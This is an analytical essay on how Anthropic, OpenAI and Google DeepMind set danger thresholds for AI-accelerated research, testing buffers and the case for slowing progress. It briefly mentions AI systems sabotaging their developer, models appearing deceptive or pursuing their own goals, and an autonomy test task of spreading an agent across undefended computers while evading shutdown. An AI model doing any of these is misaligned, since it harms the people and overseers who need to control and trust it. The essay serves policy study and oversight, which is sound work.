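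*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI companies should pause. It imagines a commitment that someone might have made in 2020, listing warning signs such as a model that appears deceptive or pretends to be aligned. According to the essay, models have since shown or nearly shown all of these signs, and nobody knows the right safeguards. The conclusion follows if one accepts the imagined commitment, but a list written with hindsight can include exactly the signs that have since appeared, so it is weaker evidence of danger than a list actually made in 2020.

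The company that defines the safeguards is also waiting to proceed. If it defines them late, it can require only the protection it already has, and so meet the requirement without making anyone safer. Defining levels early makes this harder. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, calls for developers to define at least one level of risk that their model has not reached.

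### Jumps, buffers and testing intervals

Preparing only one level ahead is not enough if a model can rise two levels between tests. If a model had gone straight from ASL-2 to ASL-4, Anthropic could have had neither tests nor safeguards for it. Automated research makes such jumps more likely because it shortens the time between levels. Anthropic's plan to lock down the weights and consider deleting them takes effect only after the dangerous model exists.

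Capability can jump without a new model. In one of OpenAI's hypothetical scenarios, its staff discover a much better way of prompting and now forecast critical cyber risk within six months. They halt the model's training until safeguards are ready, because OpenAI's rules apply to forecasts as well as test results.

The main early answer to jumps was to test often and trigger early. A **safety buffer** is the gap between where a test triggers and where the model becomes dangerous. Anthropic aimed for a buffer of 6× in effective compute and a test after every 4× increase. In the worst case, a model is just over 6× short of the danger line at one test and doesn't trigger it. By the next test, the model's effective compute has grown 4×, so it triggers the test while still about 1.5× (6 ÷ 4) short of the line.

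*Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) said that Google DeepMind would test its models often enough to have notice before one reached a threshold. The company wanted tests that it was confident would trigger at least 6× before the threshold, but it planned to test only every 6×. A model just outside that buffer at one test could therefore be almost at the threshold by the next. In the worst case, the company would have notice only if its tests triggered earlier than required.

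Anthropic built its buffer partly by testing models on tasks easier than the dangerous behavior itself. Each of its sample tasks for autonomy was supposed to take a human expert two to eight hours, and one was to write a simple program that spreads an AI agent across undefended computers. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and it triggered the threshold by passing half the tasks. Surviving on the open internet while people tried to shut it down would be much harder for a model than these tasks.

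Because the tests are spaced by growth in effective compute, they come twice as often if AI improves twice as fast. But that leaves less time to run each one. In the baseline year from Anthropic's later example, effective compute grows ninefold. At that rate, the last 1.5× of growth before the line takes about 2.2 months, and staff would have to complete a worst-case test in that time if training continued. At twice the rate, they would have about 1.1 months. Within a single training run, effective compute can rise much faster than this yearly average.

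A rule that schedules tests by the calendar implicitly sets an absolute-speed threshold, because fast enough progress would use up the buffer between tests. Anthropic added its three-month test to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools. Suppose, for illustration, that these improvements alone increased effective compute ninefold each year. A model would gain about 1.7× in three months, well inside a 6× buffer. It would gain 6× in that time only if progress reached about 3.3 times the baseline rate. With a six-month interval, about 1.6 times the baseline rate would be enough. The example exaggerates the danger, because a large part of the yearly gain comes from bigger training runs, which the compute-based tests would catch.

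Anthropic's first year with the policy showed how difficult it was to run. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had completed its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It said the delay had given staff time to get better performance out of the model, and it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. The delay was minor, but it happened because good tests took longer than the schedule allowed, and faster progress would leave even less time for them.

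Anthropic also reported that its tests in one domain had not been explicitly designed to establish the 6× buffer. To show that a buffer exists, a developer has to predict that a model with six times the effective compute would still be safe, and Anthropic said its techniques couldn't make such predictions with confidence. It relied on observation and rough estimates instead. It considered the risk minimal as long as capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but a sudden jump in capabilities would break that condition. Some tests also lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. A model that scores low for this reason is closer to the danger line than it appears, so the actual buffer is smaller than intended.

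As a backstop for rapid progress, Karnofsky proposed "limit evals", the hardest relevant tests that anyone could run in practice. One example is testing whether a model can guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a biological weapon. If the model passes, the developer should assume that it may well have the dangerous ability. But Karnofsky noted that many important AI research tasks are hard to judge without months of work and a lot of computing power. If AI research is accelerating, the next model could arrive before the developer finishes testing the last one.

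### Protection that a company can't provide

Karnofsky's proposed line for AI research covers AI that could do all the work of a leading company's main research teams at similar cost, or that dramatically accelerates progress by any other means. He suggests that the safeguards might have to include regulatory oversight and international coordination, whereas for most dangers in the early frameworks a developer could at least try to build the safeguards itself. His reason is that a small lead could become self-reinforcing and the race for it could lead to violent conflict. He also suggests a plan for dealing with AI systems that seek power, ideally one that most alignment researchers support.

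A company can lobby for a treaty but can't create one on its own. If its required safeguards include a treaty, bₙ depends on governments, and the company may have to wait indefinitely. If it leaves the treaty out, it can satisfy its own framework while the world remains unprepared. The first three frameworks mostly left treaties out. Their safeguards are largely security, testing and restrictions on use, all of which a developer controls.

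Anthropic's policy allowed a model to drop from ASL-3 to ASL-2 if society's defences against biological weapons or cyberattacks improved, since the model would then need less protection. But the policy didn't require those defences to reach any particular standard before Anthropic went ahead. Anthropic also refused to lower a model's level just because other companies' models were equally dangerous, saying that doing so would lead to a "race to the bottom".

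Another difficulty is that when one developer stops, its rivals can continue. Karnofsky expected voluntary promises to be too weak in the long run and wanted regulation, probably with international coordination. He suggested that, in the meantime, commitments could include an escape clause for a developer whose less careful rivals were close to overtaking it. METR had drafted a clause requiring such a developer to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed the company to loosen its commitments substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. In 2026, the company retreated from its duty to stop.

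## Thresholds worded as multiples of past progress, 2024 to 2026

A developer that sets its danger line at a multiple of past progress has to specify the baseline period, the measure of progress, and how long the faster pace must last. A capability threshold doesn't require these choices. Google DeepMind specified some of them in May 2024, when its example of significant acceleration was algorithms improving three times as fast. Anthropic and OpenAI later chose different definitions, and Anthropic then changed its own four times in less than two years.

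### A thousandfold year

In October 2024, Anthropic added a threshold for AI research to its policy. A model could cross it by either doing all the work of a remote entry-level researcher at the company or causing "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". The first criterion is a capability threshold, and the second is an absolute-speed threshold for which Anthropic set a number.

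The baseline was the average pace between early 2018 and early 2024. Anthropic estimated that in a typical year of that period, the computing power used to train the best models grew 4.2-fold, better algorithms added a factor of 2.8, and improvements after the main training run added a factor of 3, which multiply to about 35. Dramatic acceleration meant two such years of growth in one, or 35 × 35 = 1,225, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000.

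The factor of 3 was an informal estimate, and the line is very sensitive to it because it is squared. The line would fall to about 550 if the true figure was 2 and rise to about 2,200 if it was 4.

Anthropic applied the test to "the world's most capable model", whoever built it. The test also left out the cause of the acceleration, although the threshold was meant to cover acceleration caused by AI. In principle, the industry could have crossed the line just by buying more chips, but computing power would have had to grow about 146-fold in a year while everything else grew as usual. If computing power had grown at its usual 4.2-fold a year, software would have had to improve about 292-fold, or roughly 2.7 ordinary years of software gains in one year.

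A model that crossed the threshold required at least ASL-3 security. Anthropic also expected to need protection against theft by states, especially if the acceleration was dramatic, and a strong argument about the risk that its models were pursuing goals of their own.

Anthropic at first planned to test whether models could do certain tasks, not to measure speed. It considered a model safely below the threshold if the model couldn't do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. This shortcut is sensible because a model that can't do these tasks is unlikely to double the pace of AI research, but it only works while models fail them.

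Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (March 2025) split the threshold in two. AI R&D-4 covered models that could do the work of an entry-level researcher. It required ASL-3 security and an argument that the company had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. AI R&D-5 covered dramatic acceleration, kept the thousandfold figure, and required at least ASL-4 security, which was meant to stop state attackers.

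Two months later, Anthropic acknowledged that the danger at AI R&D-4 was generally sabotage by AI systems working inside the company, rather than theft of the weights. The one fixed standard attached to that threshold therefore mostly addressed a different problem, and Anthropic had to address sabotage through the argument about misaligned models.

### From a fixed period to an estimate

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, AI R&D-4, but wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk to avoid relying on that judgement alone.

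Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the entry-level researcher threshold, which Anthropic had barely been able to show its models were below. The new threshold covered AI that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. Anthropic would consider it crossed when a model "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". The policy still addressed the danger behind AI R&D-4 in a separate entry for AI systems with the opportunity to commit serious sabotage.

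The February wording kept the old period but dropped effective compute and the thousandfold figure, so readers could take "progress" to mean different things. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), from April, defined progress in terms of the overall capabilities of AI models and gave two ways to cross the line. The first was that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second was that progress reached double "the rate we'd expect in the absence of significant AI contributions". For the second, Anthropic also had to find it plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounted for a substantial part of the doubling, and that the trend could lead to still greater acceleration.

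This changed the baseline from a historical period to a hypothetical present. Nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would be improving its models today without their help, so that speed has to be estimated.

In July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) added a second baseline, the fastest extended progress that the company had observed without significant help from AI. Let r be the current rate of progress, rₙ the rate expected now without AI's help, and r_f the fastest rate observed before AI helped much. The April rule fires when

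r ≥ 2 × rₙ

and the July rule fires when

r ≥ 2 × the larger of rₙ and r_f

Suppose a developer's models gained 10 points a year at their fastest, before AI contributed much to the research. The easy discoveries have since run out, so the pace would now be 5 points a year without AI, but with AI's help it is still 10. This triggers the April rule, because AI has doubled the pace, but the July rule doesn't trigger until the pace reaches 20, twice the earlier peak.

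Anthropic made the change to account for cases where AI-driven gains only offset a slowdown from other causes. It argued that the gains might continue to offset the slowdown, so progress would stay steady instead of accelerating. The threshold is meant to detect "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", which Anthropic admitted had been hard to turn into a test.

That is a reasonable defence if the only worry is a runaway loop, but a weaker one if the worry is that people will lose track of what AI systems are doing. A company whose models do half its research has much more unfamiliar work to check than one whose staff do everything, yet neither triggers the rule if research continues at the old pace. The July version is also harder to meet in every respect that changed. The baseline can only be the same or higher, and further acceleration must now seem "likely" rather than just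 possible.

The baseline must span at least three generations of models, so that one unusually quick release doesn't set the standard. The rule sets no matching minimum for the acceleration itself. It applies to what Anthropic can "observe or expect", so a convincing forecast is enough.

In Anthropic's example of the rule, effective compute grows ninefold in a baseline year and 81-fold in a year of doubled progress. These rates equal monthly growth of about 20% and about 44%. Growth of 18-fold in a year, twice the baseline multiple, would raise the pace of progress by only about a third.

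The result also depends heavily on the baseline. The ninefold growth in the example is an illustration, and Anthropic's estimate in 2024 was 35-fold. A year of 200-fold growth is 2.4 times as fast as a ninefold baseline but only 1.5 times as fast as a 35-fold one, so two companies with identical progress and the same rule could reach opposite conclusions if they used different baselines.

### OpenAI's one-fifth test

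OpenAI's April 2025 framework has two levels for what it calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. High is defined by how much a model helps researchers, not by the speed of progress, and models that reach it require tighter security.

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold when it can carry out AI research entirely on its own. OpenAI accepts as evidence an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. It also accepts a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from its model o1 to o3, in "1/5th the wall-clock time" that equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". OpenAI gives the example of a generation in four weeks, which implies that one took 20 weeks in 2024. If a model reached Critical,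 OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

One criticism of the speed test is that about three years of progress would pass before the threshold was met. At five times the 2024 pace, each month contains five months of ordinary progress, so the total depends on how many months count as the "several" that the test requires.

| Months at five times the 2024 pace | Ordinary progress in that time |
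|---|---|
| 3 | 15 months |
| 6 | 30 months |
| 7 | 35 months |

The criticism is therefore right if "several months" means about seven, but its figure is roughly double what it should be if the phrase means three. Even 15 months is a long time to keep building more capable models in a condition that OpenAI considers critical. But the requirement also keeps the company from halting because of a single lucky release. A research agent that clearly outperformed human scientists would cross the threshold immediately, although a developer might find that harder to establish than a release date.

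Acceleration below the threshold never triggers the speed test, however long it lasts. At four times the 2024 pace, a developer would make as much progress in three years as it would have made in 12 at the 2024 pace. A rule could cover this case by measuring the extra progress since the baseline instead of the pace, but none of the three companies uses such a rule.

### Google DeepMind's "historical rates"

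The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, gave a tripling of the pace of algorithmic progress as an example of how much acceleration would meet its threshold. The September 2025 version gives no number. Its threshold is met when the company has used a model to accelerate AI development and AI progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates" as a result. A separate level covers models that can fully automate the work of any team at Google that improves AI, at about the same cost.

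The company requires stronger security at each level. It also extended its safety case reviews to large internal deployments. In these reviews, staff assess a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe.

Google's wording doesn't specify when "historical rates" begin or how much acceleration counts as "substantially." This vagueness avoids the false precision of a figure like 1,000 and lets the company consider evidence that doesn't fit one index. But even with perfect data about Google's progress, an outsider couldn't tell whether the company had crossed the line. Because the wording compares progress only with the past, Google would also stay below the line if its models merely made up for a slowdown from other causes, as it would under Anthropic's July rule.

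### The multiples on one scale

Anthropic's multiple of two and OpenAI's multiple of five refer to overall progress, while Google DeepMind's original multiple of three referred to algorithmic progress alone. They can be compared by assuming, as in Anthropic's example, that computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a baseline year, and that automation speeds up only algorithmic progress.

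If computing power and algorithms each contribute one unit of progress in a baseline year, then progress that is k times as fast totals 2k units a year. Computing power still contributes one unit, so algorithms must contribute 2k − 1.

| Line | Overall progress | Algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, double the rate | 2× | 3× |
| Google DeepMind, example of May 2024 | 2× | 3× |
| OpenAI, one-fifth of the time | 5× | 9× |

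Under these assumptions, Anthropic's threshold and Google DeepMind's original one are the same. OpenAI's is much higher: nine years of algorithmic progress at the ordinary rate within one year, or four and a half years' worth within six months.

The gap widens further when measured by how fast researchers work. Under the square-root rule in Cotra's simple model, researchers must work nine times as fast for algorithms to improve three times as fast, and 81 times as fast for algorithms to improve nine times as fast. Both figures would be higher if the calculation accounted for discoveries getting harder to find.

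OpenAI's High level corresponds to a much smaller speedup. If giving every researcher a good assistant is like doubling the staff, then under the same model algorithms would improve about 1.4 times as fast and overall progress would be about 1.2 times as fast. The comparison is crude, because an AI assistant, unlike a new employee, can work all night. But it suggests that OpenAI has one threshold near the start of the acceleration and another far along it, with none in between.

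### The reason and the trigger

The companies' reasons for setting these thresholds are more alike than the thresholds themselves. In 2024, Anthropic feared rapid advances "potentially outpacing our ability to evaluate and address emerging risks". OpenAI worries that its oversight will become insufficient. In 2025, Google DeepMind was concerned about acceleration to "potentially destabilizing levels".

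| Framework | What the company fears | What crosses the line | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Progress outpaces its ability to evaluate and address risks | Two years of 2018 to 2024 progress in one | Security and an argument about misaligned goals |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Other dangers develop very quickly, or the balance of power shifts | Twice the larger of two baselines, plausibly because of automation | Security research, logs, alignment assessments and external review |
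| OpenAI, April 2025 | Oversight can't find and contain new risks | A fifth of the 2024 time for several months | Halt until it has specified safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Acceleration destabilises | Progress substantially faster than historical rates | Security and safety case reviews |

The concern in the 2024 Anthropic policy and the OpenAI framework is that dangers could outpace the company's ability to handle them, but the speed triggers measure only how fast AI improves. OpenAI's threshold would stay the same whether the company tripled the quality of its oversight or dismissed everyone who does it.

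A multiple can still be a good stand-in for the comparison under certain conditions. Let p be the fastest pace that safeguards can match, as a multiple of the baseline r₀. Using the earlier symbols, where s is the rate at which safeguards improve and R′(C) is the extra protection that each added point of capability requires,

p = s ÷ (R′(C) × r₀)

The shortfall in protection starts to grow when progress exceeds p times the baseline. A threshold set at k times the baseline marks that point only if k equals p.

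Suppose safeguards can keep up with AI progress at up to 1.3 times the baseline pace. Progress at 1.9 times the baseline wouldn't trigger Anthropic's rule, but each year safeguards would fall further behind, by 0.6 of the protection that a year of baseline progress requires. Progress could run at 4.9 times the baseline without meeting OpenAI's speed test, and safeguards would then fall behind by another 3.6 baseline years each year. If AI speeds up safety work too, so that safeguards can keep up with 3 times the baseline pace, Anthropic's threshold is reached while safeguards are still gaining on AI progress, and OpenAI's is still reached too late. If safeguards were already falling behind at the baseline pace, the shortfall grows even without acceleration.

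None of the three companies derived its multiple from an estimate of p, which is the main weakness of the figures. Two and five are round numbers, and the companies chose them without showing that safeguards could cope with a pace just below them. There are still reasons to watch speed, including the possibility that speed is dangerous in itself, but those reasons would also need to support the particular number.

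The responses to crossing a threshold do take safety readiness into account. OpenAI's halt lasts until it has specified adequate safeguards, so the company has to consider readiness once it crosses the line, even though the trigger doesn't measure it. If it relied on the speed test, months of very fast progress will have passed by then.

In its current policy, Anthropic responds with a list of projects. The company will collect logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It will complete ambitious research on security against the best-resourced attackers, test its models for misalignment, partly by examining their internal workings, and search for weaknesses in its safeguards more effectively than the outsiders it pays to find them. At least one independent expert must review its reports on all this. The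 company could finish all these useful, sometimes demanding projects and still fall short of what its models require. The policy recommends that companies across the industry make a strong argument that their safeguards suffice. Anthropic doesn't promise to follow its industry recommendations unconditionally, but it does promise to require such an argument, and to delay development as needed, when it has a clear lead over its competitors.

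### Deciding whether Anthropic had doubled its pace

In May, METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about automated research, and expected the company to revise the public version. Anthropic's threshold was first seriously tested in the second half of 2026, when the next report led to a closer dispute.

According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) described a large speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but called it plausible that the company's overall speed-up exceeded two. METR's figure of 1.97, mentioned in the first section, came from one of the indicators in the private version. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative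 than "less than two".

METR was right about this. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is smaller than the rounding in Anthropic's first version of the threshold, which treated a thousandfold increase in a year as twice the baseline pace when it was 1.94 times. The gap is also much smaller than the uncertainty in the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR's later assessment put progress since October 2025 at about twice the earlier rate, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3. Given that range, a company could be well below the threshold or well above it.

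Choosing the baseline is part of the difficulty. Mowshowitz gives METR's comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025, while AP (2026) reported the finding as a doubling of Anthropic's pace from a year earlier. Under Anthropic's rule, the baseline must be the fastest extended period of progress without significant help from AI. If models were already helping noticeably in 2025, a baseline that includes that year is too high, which makes the multiple too low.

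Another difficulty is deciding what to measure. METR relied in public on an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. According to Brinsa, most of the METR staff involved concluded that capabilities "on well-specified tasks" were probably improving about twice as fast. The threshold, however, concerns capabilities as a whole. If models are improving more slowly at vague, open-ended work, which includes a good deal of research and is harder to score, the index overstates the overall pace.

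Zinner reports that in August, Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had started the acceleration in 2025, but thought that its models had been a key factor in keeping it going. METR reached a similar view of the later period. Whether automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling depends on whether the question is why the pace rose or why it hasn't fallen back. For a rule meant to catch a self-reinforcing loop, the second question seems more relevant, because such a loop can sustain itself even if something else started it.

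Most of the researchers involved had leaned towards thinking that Anthropic hadn't crossed the line by mid-July. In early November, Cotra, who works at METR but hadn't seen the unredacted report, concluded that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed it. She cited as supporting evidence informal reports from Anthropic's staff that internal models made them about 12 times as productive, which is close to the tenfold speed-up she estimates a doubling requires. People often misjudge their own productivity, so the closeness of the two figures may be partly luck.

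Anthropic's filings for investors changed almost as quickly. On 26 October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold on the basis of its expectations, and removed a sentence saying that none of its current models exceeded it. Zinner notes that Anthropic had said the day before, in its documentation for the new model Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

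Both statements can be true because, since April, the speed test has concerned the pace across models, so a single model can fall short while the trend qualifies. Anthropic also said that Mythos 5.2 didn't seem close to being able to replace all its researchers. But the filing didn't say which future models the company had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or when, and METR couldn't publish the forecasts it had seen. Allowing forecasts lets a developer act before the evidence is complete, but it also makes the decision harder for anyone else to check and would let a less cautious company forecast that there was no danger.

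## Whether speed is dangerous in itself: the arguments of 2025 and 2026

If fast progress were dangerous whatever the state of the safeguards, a multiple of the past rate of progress would be a natural danger line. Several arguments from 2025 and 2026 seem to support that premise. We can test them by imagining that everything sped up together, including AI models, alignment research, legislatures, construction, rival countries and human thought. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, point out that history would then follow the same course in less time. If a danger disappears in this imaginary world, it comes from one thing moving faster than another, and we need to identify the slower thing.

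### How fast progress could become

MacAskill and Moorhouse work at Forethought, a research organisation that studies very rapid AI progress. They think AI that can replace human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They estimate that human research effort grows by about 4% a year, while the amount of thinking AI systems can do grows 25-fold each year. AI's growth has little effect on total research effort as long as people have to do most of the research, but once AI systems match human researchers, the total starts to grow much faster.

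Extra researchers bring diminishing returns, and the model allows for this in two ways. If N is total research effort, A is the level of technology and c is a constant, technology grows each year at the rate

g = c × N^0.75 × A^(−2.4)

Doubling research effort (N) raises the pace of progress by only about 68%, because researchers often duplicate each other's work. Doubling the level of technology (A) cuts the pace to about a fifth, since the easy discoveries come first. To keep up ten times the usual pace for a decade, research effort has to jump about 21-fold at the start and then grow by 40% a year, a total increase of roughly 600-fold. In a scenario that MacAskill and Moorhouse consider conservative, research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold over the decade, which in the model produces more than 300 years' worth of progress.

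The formula covers only thinking. Research also needs laboratories, equipment and trials on people, so MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the required increase to 10,000-fold, which their scenario still easily exceeds. But they also mention a less favourable model, where progress rises only with the logarithm of research effort. The ten-million-fold increase then barely produces the required pace, and they concede that their case is no longer clear if discoveries also get harder to find.

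Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains why extra research effort may achieve so little. A manufacturer that doubles all its inputs can at least make twice as many of the same goods, but two research teams that do the same work produce almost nothing more than one team would, since nobody needs a second copy of a discovery.

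A century of progress in a decade is therefore far from certain, but the case for a danger line doesn't depend on it. A much smaller acceleration could cause trouble if safeguards barely speed up.

### Work that AI can't hurry

MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term "asymmetric acceleration" for technological change speeding up more than human decision-making. They compare it to living through all the technological change of the past century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People would have to make the same decisions with a tenth of the time to think. AI advisers could help, but treaties take years to negotiate, politicians serve fixed terms, and people need time to learn enough to make good decisions.

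In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Congress can take several years to act, and in that time AI could go from an amusing toy to what he calls a country of geniuses in a datacenter. He adds that legislatures are often slow for good reason, because governments shouldn't use their grave powers hastily.

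A formula called Amdahl's law shows how much the slow parts matter. It dates from 1967 and originally concerned computers that split a calculation between several processors. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of a job that AI can speed up, and s is how many times faster AI makes that share. (Both letters had other meanings in earlier sections.) If the job used to take one unit of time, the part that AI can't speed up still takes 1 − p, and the rest now takes p/s. However large s becomes, the overall speed-up can't exceed 1/(1 − p). The limit is four if a quarter of the work stays as slow as before, and ten if a tenth does. *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (Duraisamy, 2025) applies the formula to science, where the slow parts include building telescopes and certifying aircraft. The number in the title of the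 essay *AI's most important number has never been measured* is the share that AI can't speed up.

Suppose a developer needs 12 months to upgrade its security. Building secure rooms and hiring and vetting staff take nine of those months, and AI doesn't speed them up. Software takes the other three, so p is 0.25. The developer starts a year before it expects to have a model that requires the upgrade. Then capability progress doubles in speed, and the model arrives after six months.

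| Speed-up of the software work | Overall speed-up | Length of the upgrade | Time the model is ready before the upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 12 months | 6 months |
| 2× | 1.14 | 10.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 10× | 1.29 | 9.3 months | 3.3 months |
| Unlimited | 1.33 | 9 months | 3 months |

Even if the software work took no time, the developer would have to hold the model back for three months or use it without adequate security. The upgrade can keep pace only if capabilities advance at no more than 1.33 times the old rate, which is well below the multiples in developers' frameworks.

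With AI doubling the speed of the software work, a developer that began six months sooner would finish in month 4.5, before the model arrived, and the fast progress would do no harm. But it would have to plan for a model much less like anything it had tested. It would have to start at least 10.5 months ahead, which at double speed covers 21 months of ordinary progress, whereas at the old pace it only had to predict what a model 12 months away would require.

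The formula also applies to capability research. If a quarter of that work can't be accelerated, because experiments need computing power and time to run, the research can speed up at most fourfold. Capability progress could then go up to three times as fast as the security upgrade (4 ÷ 1.33). If three quarters of both kinds of work stayed slow, neither could speed up much more than the other. Showing that AI progress will outrun its safeguards therefore requires evidence that slow steps make up a larger share of the work on safeguards than of capability research.

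Some slow steps can also be shortened. MacAskill and Moorhouse recount that in 2020 the US drug regulator held its key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because it had to give 15 days' public notice. A government can shorten a notice period, though this leaves people less time to object. Human judgement may be harder to speed up. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models the slow part of a task as the decisions that an AI system's background doesn't cover. Safeguards for unfamiliar AI models probably involve many such decisions.

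Governments can also do the slow work in advance. Amodei proposes a law that would require outside testing of the most powerful models for four kinds of risk, including automated research, and let the government block dangerous models. Passing it might take years, but a regulator could then act on a test result without waiting for a new law.

The calendar-time argument therefore compares the speed of AI progress with the speed of something else, and it fails if that other thing speeds up equally or has a long enough head start. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue only that rapid technological progress would create distinctive problems that people should prepare for. They say they aren't arguing that it would be worse than the usual kind.

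### Less time between a warning and a disaster

MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that at ten times the historical pace, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had had only 24 hours to decide, they would have taken a quite different and far riskier course.

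The comparison exaggerates a little, because faster AI research wouldn't necessarily make a crisis between governments unfold faster. But it could shorten the time between the first sign that models have a dangerous ability and the first harmful use of it. In *Should we pace AI self-improvement* (2026), Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, distinguish between automated research making dangers arrive sooner and its reducing human oversight.

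Lost time matters more for some defences than for others. Software companies can use a new model to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get it, and the US government runs a 30-day early access programme that gives defenders time to do this. If equally large jumps in hacking ability came every week, four more could arrive within the 30 days. Biological defence is harder, because people can't be patched like software and protective equipment takes a long time to make and distribute. Fist and Khan suggest that attackers may have a lasting advantage in biology, and that acceleration would leave defenders even less time.

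For dangers people can foresee, this is the calendar-time argument again. A country that has already stockpiled masks, for example, doesn't need a long warning. But MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect dangers nobody has imagined. They say that if the technology of the following century had arrived between 1925 and 1935, even people trying hard to predict it wouldn't have foreseen many of the main problems.

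A more serious difficulty for a relative-speed threshold is that a developer can only use its own estimate of the safeguards its models require. If that estimate is too low, the developer can be well ahead of it and still have inadequate safeguards. When progress is slow, small accidents and unexpected test results reveal such mistakes while they are still easy to correct, but when it is fast, several more capable models may arrive before anyone has understood the first bad result.

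Even this danger would disappear if people learned proportionally faster. But no readiness score can detect it, because the score itself is what's mistaken. High speed is therefore a reason to distrust the score and demand a wider margin. Supporters of speed limits later made a related argument, using a car's braking distance as an analogy.

### What slowing down buys

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here only for himself, has given one of the clearest accounts of the relative view. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, names three "security factors":

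- **Safety progress** is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely.
- **Risk evaluation** is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given development is.
- **Capability restraint** is the ability to steer AI development or hold it back when safety requires it.

In *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), Carlsmith explains how safety progress, risk evaluation and capability restraint fit together. A developer has a "capability frontier", the most powerful systems it has built or deployed so far, and a "safety range", the most powerful systems it could build or deploy safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. He compares this to exploring a dark cave with patches of slime that release poison gas when touched. Safety progress is a heat-lamp that melts the slime, risk evaluation is a flashlight, and capability restraint is the ability to stand still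 until the way is clear.

If a developer makes no safety progress, slowing down only postpones the danger. Suppose its frontier is at 100 on some capability scale and its safety range ends at 120. Without safety progress, it will leave the range in one year if capability rises by 20 points a year, and in four years if it rises by 5. If the safety range also grows by 5 points a year, the slow developer never leaves it, while the fast one leaves after 16 months. Going slowly helps because safety work takes time, and Carlsmith expects this to remain true even if AI systems do most or all of that work.

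Carlsmith also estimates when the delay stops being worthwhile. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1% a year. Safe superintelligence might remove much of both risks, so delaying it leaves people exposed to them for longer. He concludes that another year of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by at least a threshold between 0.1 and 1 percentage points, depending on whether one counts humanity's survival or the lives of people alive now.

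For example, if the risk is 20% and a year of alignment research lowers it by 2 percentage points, waiting is clearly worthwhile on either count. If another year would lower it by only 0.05 points, waiting does more harm than good, even if the remaining risk is high. Carlsmith thinks the early gains would probably justify a delay of at least a few years. His main worry is that the world might become more dangerous during a pause, for instance if existing AI made biological weapons easier to build.

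He therefore objects to a pause that lasts until somebody proves further development is safe. He prefers restraint that works like a developer's safety framework, with new standards at each level of capability and a way to meet them. That requires deciding when to go ahead as well as when to stop, and a speed limit alone isn't enough to decide both.

Some of the strongest advocates of slowing AI also give readiness as their reason. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, called for delaying superintelligence until 2040 so that the world is ready for it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's leader, says in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox that the first principle of such a plan is to "buy time" and that AI research should move at a more regular pace.

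### A sudden lead with well-behaved AI

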